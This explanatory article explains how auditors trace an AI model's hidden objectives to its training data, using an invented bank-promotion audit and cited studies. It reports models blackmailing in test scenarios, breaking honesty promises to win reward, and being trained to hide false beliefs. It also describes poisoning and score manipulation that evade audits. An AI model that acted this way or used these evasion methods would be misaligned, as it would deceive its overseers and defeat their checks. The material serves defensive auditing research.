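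If there are no records of which model wrote the data, an auditor may be able to identify it from the text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that several recent models could tell almost perfectly which of three major laboratories had produced a text. Identifying the exact model was harder and depended on how long it had been public. The models also tended to attribute text from some new open-weight models to Anthropic or OpenAI, which is consistent with reports that the developers of those open-weight models had trained them on the two companies' outputs. An auditor could therefore attribute text to a teacher model when a student trained on its outputs wrote it. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues study the related problem of identifying a student's teacher from the student's outputs, given a limited list of candidates.

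An auditor can know which teacher model wrote a training example without knowing the prompt, the rejected answers or the data used to train the teacher. This problem arises even with Olmo 3, an unusually open model. According to Engels and Nanda, the fine-tuning answers they took from its data came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The developers of both teachers have released the weights but not the training data, so an auditor could test how the teachers behave but could not trace a trait to the documents it came from.

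## From a ranked list to a finding about an objective

An attribution method produces only a ranked list, even with complete records of where the training data came from. To reach a conclusion about an objective, the auditor must first show that the highest-ranked data changed the behavior, which retraining can settle. The auditor must then test the model itself to find out what it learned from that data.

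### An audit in seven steps

The early steps cost little and can end the search, so they come first.

| Step | Decision before moving on |
|---|---|
| Measure the behavior on many prompts and at every available checkpoint | Is the behavior real, and which training stage should the search start with? |
| Search the data for relevant names and phrases | Is there an obvious cause to test by retraining? |
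| Build contrast queries | Do the two answers differ only in the suspected respect? |
| Score the data from the likeliest stage | Does the ranking hold up across different queries? |
| Group the data, and read the top and bottom of the ranking | Does any group appear more often than its size would explain? |
| Write down rival explanations | Which new prompts would separate them? |
| Retrain without the suspect data | Does the behavior change more than it does without comparable data? |

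In an invented audit, testers suspect that a 7-billion-parameter assistant promotes Corvin Bank. The assistant's last training stage used 260,000 preference pairs. The auditor writes 400 requests for advice, each listing the terms of Corvin, a large bank, and Alder, a small one. Alder's terms are always better. The assistant recommends Corvin in 44% of its answers, compared with 12% for the checkpoint saved just before preference training. Each rate has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise, and the auditor starts with the preference data.

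The stage at which a behavior appears is only a first guess about its origin. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic first blamed post-training for blackmail in test scenarios, but later concluded that the cause was already present in the pretrained model and that post-training had failed to suppress it. Early data can also lose its effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on misaligned documents made a model less aligned in settings close to the training text, but that this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning.

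A word search finds Corvin in 1,300 pairs. The accepted answer is more favorable to the bank in 520 of them and the rejected answer in 510, so these pairs don't explain the slant. Even when a word search succeeds, someone has to read the matches. When OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins, staff found that mentions of raccoons and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

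For the first query, the auditor subtracts the log-probability of "It depends on your needs" from that of "I'd choose Corvin." Scoring both answers in every pair takes under two hours at 84 sequences per second, the speed the dattri-LLM library reached on a model of this size. In most of the 8,000 highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer picks one option and the rejected answer declines to choose. The auditor removes these pairs and repeats preference training. Recommendations of Corvin fall from 44% to 33%, which appears to confirm that these pairs were a cause.

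But recommendations of Alder also fall by a quarter, from 36% to 27%. The pairs had taught the assistant to choose a bank, without affecting which one it chose. The query had compared a decisive answer with an evasive one, and the retraining check had the same flaw because it counted only recommendations of Corvin.

The second query compares "I'd choose Corvin" with "I'd choose Alder" and averages over prompts that list the banks in either order. One supplier wrote 5,200 of the new top 8,000 pairs. It wrote 15% of the whole dataset, so we would expect about 1,200 by chance. In most of its pairs, the accepted answer recommends a large company over a smaller one with better terms. Only 90 of the 8,000 pairs mention Corvin.

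In the lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer usually recommends the smaller company. The bottom of Goodfire's ranking of Olmo 2's preference data was also the reverse of the top. There, the accepted answers refused requests and the rejected answers complied. Comparing the two ends of a ranking helps an auditor see what it measures.

The auditor now has three possible explanations: the assistant promotes Corvin, favors large companies in general, or misreads the terms. When asked which bank charges less, it answers correctly 97% of the time, so misreading is unlikely. The auditor then retrains the model without the second group of 8,000 pairs and, separately for comparison, without 8,000 other pairs from the same supplier, matched for subject and length. Each figure for a retrained model is an average over three runs.

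| Model | Corvin | Alder | Neither | Corvin's share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12% | 48% | 40% | 20% |
| After preference training | 44% | 36% | 20% | 55% |
| Retrained without the first 8,000 pairs | 33% | 27% | 40% | 55% |
| Retrained without the second 8,000 pairs | 24% | 56% | 20% | 30% |
| Retrained without the comparison pairs | 43% | 37% | 20% | 54% |

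Removing data also shortens training, which could itself change a behavior. The comparison group controls for this. In their study of bad advice, Paulo and colleagues also tried repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant, and saw almost no difference in the results.

### From the data to the objective

The retraining check supports the claim that this data increased this behavior. An auditor needs separate evidence to claim that the data teaches a particular objective, and further evidence to claim that the model has that objective.

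Let A be the explanation that the assistant promotes Corvin, B the explanation that it favors large companies, and E a piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If the second 8,000 pairs taught the assistant either of these things, removing them should reduce recommendations of Corvin. The first ratio on the right is therefore about 1, and the result barely changes the odds between A and B, however large the reduction. So few of the pairs mention Corvin that their text favors B, but models can learn things from data that no reader would notice.

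What a model learns from a dataset also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

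The earlier documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations, so the conversations contributed. An auditor who queried the cheese preferences would probably trace them to the same conversations in both models, even though the models had learned different values.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every training environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Examining more of the training levels could not have shown whether the agent had learned to seek the coin or the location.

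The auditor therefore needs situations in which the rival explanations predict different behavior. The table shows three such tests for the invented assistant.

| Test | If it promotes Corvin | If it favors large companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvin against a larger bank with identical terms | Usually chooses Corvin | Usually chooses the larger bank | Chooses Corvin in 14% of answers |
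| A large insurer against a small one with better terms, neither connected to Corvin | Usually chooses the small insurer | Often chooses the large insurer | Chooses the large insurer in 52% |
| Summaries of lawsuits against Corvin and other large banks | Omits more about Corvin | Treats the banks alike | Omits the main allegation in 4% of summaries for Corvin and 5% for the others |

The model retrained without the second 8,000 pairs chooses the large insurer in only 29% of answers, so the same data contributes to the wider preference. The auditor can report that the assistant learned from preference data, mostly from one supplier, to favor large companies over better terms. Before calling this an objective, the auditor would also want to know whether the preference affects other tasks, such as making purchases for a user. The tests can't rule out a loyalty to Corvin that appears only under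 untested conditions.

More capable models may recognize such tests and give the answer they think the evaluator wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tries to avoid this problem by changing what a model believes. It studies reward-seeking, in which a model does what it thinks its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves like a well-aligned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

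The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other's described the opposite preferences. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training broke an explicit promise of honesty in 87% of tests when the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

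This is direct evidence about what the model responds to, which a ranking of documents doesn't provide. But it doesn't show whether the model seeks reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues also treat a model as reward-seeking only on particular kinds of input, since it might behave differently in ordinary conversation.

### What an empty result means

Suppose instead that no group of documents stands out and no removal changes the model's behavior. The model may have no hidden objective, but there are at least four other explanations.

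| Explanation | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| The prompts did not elicit the objective | Vary the subject, the user's stated views, the tools available and possible triggers |
| The responsible data was missing, or nobody scored it | List the data from every stage, including discarded answers and rewards, and score samples of what remains |
| The cause is spread over many documents | Add up scores by source, and retrain without whole groups |
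| The method failed | Plant a known trait in a copy of the data and try to trace it |

For the last check, the auditor might alter 300 preference pairs to favor a particular airline, retrain the model and repeat the whole analysis. If none of the 300 ranks near the top, the empty result for Corvin is almost useless as evidence. If most do, the method can find a trait about as concentrated and visible as the planted one, though it may still miss subtler traits.

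A rough calculation shows how little an empty result may prove. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the prompts elicit a hidden objective if one exists, an 80% chance that the auditor then scores the responsible data, a 60% chance that the cause is concentrated enough to find, and a 70% chance that the method then ranks it correctly. The chance of finding the objective is the product of the four, about 17%. If p is the initial probability that there is a hidden objective and d is the chance of finding it, the probability after an empty result is

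p(1 − d) / (1 − pd),

assuming the audit never finds an objective that isn't there. With p at 10%, it falls only to about 8.5%.

### What cheaper tools can answer

Influence functions are only one way to search a training set. The alternatives usually take less computation, and they answer different questions.

| Tool | Question it answers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text matching | Does this wording appear in the data? | Paraphrases |
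| Semantic search | Which documents have a similar meaning? | Influential documents about something else |
| Classifier | Does this text belong to a known category, such as harmful advice? | Problems its developers did not anticipate |
| Judge model | Would a careful reader notice the suspected trait in this text? | Traits that are not visible in the text |
| Influence function | Which examples would change this behavior if they had more or less weight? | Effects outside its approximations |

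OLMoTrace, by Liu and colleagues, finds verbatim matches between a model's response and its training data. It uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so it can locate any phrase without reading the whole corpus. For each position in a response, it finds the longest passage that also occurs in the data. It keeps the passages with the least common combinations of words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by keyword similarity. In one case, it found a line of arithmetic from a model's solution to a competition problem word for word in the post-training data. The match is a useful clue, although the model might have produced the line without having seen it.

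Small changes in wording can defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested *OLMoTrace* on code snippets after renaming their variables and other identifiers. *OLMoTrace* still did well on very short snippets, but for those longer than 15 tokens its ranking score was 30 to 45 points below a competing method's, because each new name interrupted a match.

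Semantic search can handle paraphrases, but it also finds documents that only share a topic. *DataDignity* tested this with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and decoys that covered the same subjects without the facts needed for the answer. The best of seven standard search methods placed the correct source in its top ten 35% of the time on average. A ranking model trained for the task raised this to 52%.

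Judge models and classifiers such as WildGuard are good at finding visibly bad text, but judges can be expensive. Goodfire's judge cost about 17 times as much to run as its probe. A simple filter can reduce the number of texts a judge has to read. Anthropic used one to look for cases where its models had accessed the internet during tests. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

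### What outside auditors can do

Developers can carry out all seven steps, while outsiders can usually do so only for fully open models. Goodfire's study, for example, depended on the published checkpoints and preference data of Olmo 2.

With open weights but no training data, an auditor can still measure the behavior and examine the model's activations. They can also fine-tune the model on a suspicious public dataset and apply attribution to that fine-tuning run, but the result would show what the dataset can do to the model, not whether the developer used it. An auditor with only a chat interface can do little more than test for the behavior.

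A developer could also compute the scores and show the auditor only the relevant documents. This would protect the rest of the data, but the auditor would have to trust the developer's calculation and the model it used.

### Manipulating the scores

Such trust could be misplaced, because whoever trains a model can change the influence scores without changing the data or the formula. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) showed this in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* by searching near an honestly trained model's parameters for a model with similar accuracy that gave a chosen training example a very high score. On three image datasets, they moved the chosen example to first place in 64% to 88% of attempts while losing at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. Allowing a larger loss raised the best success rate to 94%.

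These were linear classifiers with at most about 200,000 parameters, so the attack may be much harder on a language model. Yadav and colleagues also proved that there can be examples whose scores no choice of model can manipulate.

Scores that are invented outright are easier to detect, at least for small models. In a two-class linear model with d parameters, each genuine score is an inner product of two lists of d numbers, so a table of genuine scores has at most d linearly independent rows. An auditor can check this with roughly d test examples. A language model has billions of parameters, so the check would require billions of test examples.

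Data suppliers can manipulate scores too. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied suppliers whose pay depends on their data's influence. Unusual examples tend to be influential, so an attack that made the data more unusual increased the payment by 185% to 643%. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) examined training in which several organizations keep their data private and share only model updates. One participant could greatly increase its measured contribution by adding small batches of synthetic data. The shared model stayed accurate, and defenses that look for abnormal updates did not detect the attack.

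In an audit, a dishonest supplier would more likely want to lower the scores of the responsible documents. The data-poisoning attack that Rubinstein and Hopkins describe, which ordinary influence functions would miss, is closer to this threat.

Even without an attack, small changes to the training data can alter influence rankings. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) derives bounds on how much an influence estimate can change when the data distribution shifts by a limited amount. These bounds could help an auditor decide which differences in rank to ignore.

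Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several attribution methods and report the one that supports a preferred claim. An auditor can reduce this risk by fixing the query, method, damping and comparison group before seeing any results. Independent retraining also helps, because removing documents wrongly identified as responsible should not reduce the behavior. It can't reveal responsible documents that were ranked low through manipulation, so the auditor should also test groups of documents chosen without using the scores.

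### Auditing the data or the model

Some researchers value attribution mainly for finding and fixing root causes. OpenAI's goblin investigation supports this view, even though it relied on counting words and comparing rewards instead of influence functions. After finding the reward responsible, the company removed it and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt in its coding tool, Codex. An instruction like this can suppress a habit in one product, but correcting the reward and data can prevent it in later models.

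Draganov and colleagues argue that auditing the data is not enough. They produced data that covertly gave models a favorable attitude toward a chosen subject, then tried to filter it out. A judge model flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, even when it was given the subject and the method used to make the data. They also trained a classifier on examples of the poisoned answers, which a real defender would not have, but filtering with it still failed to stop three of four attacks. They recommend also examining the model's internals and auditing the finished model.

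Their defenses inspected the data without measuring its effect on the trained model, so their failure doesn't show that influence functions would fail. Rosser and colleagues' attribution methods partly succeeded on data from the same study.

Audits of the finished model have weaknesses too. When Draganov and colleagues questioned poisoned models directly, a judge noticed something wrong in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. But questioning worked much less well when the attitude appeared only after a trigger, and Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case.

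*Diff Mining* (2026) reports a more successful examination. Its method looks for the tokens whose scores changed most between the original model and its fine-tuned version. The researchers applied it to a model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. On Spanish text, the top tokens included words for colors, which matched one of the beliefs, and "AI", which pointed to the common theme.

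*Diff Mining* finds signs of what a model has learned without searching its training data, but it does not identify the documents responsible. An auditor could turn one of these signs into a contrast query and use attribution to look for those documents. Starting with the data alone is riskier because the same examples can teach different models different values, as the cheese experiment shows.
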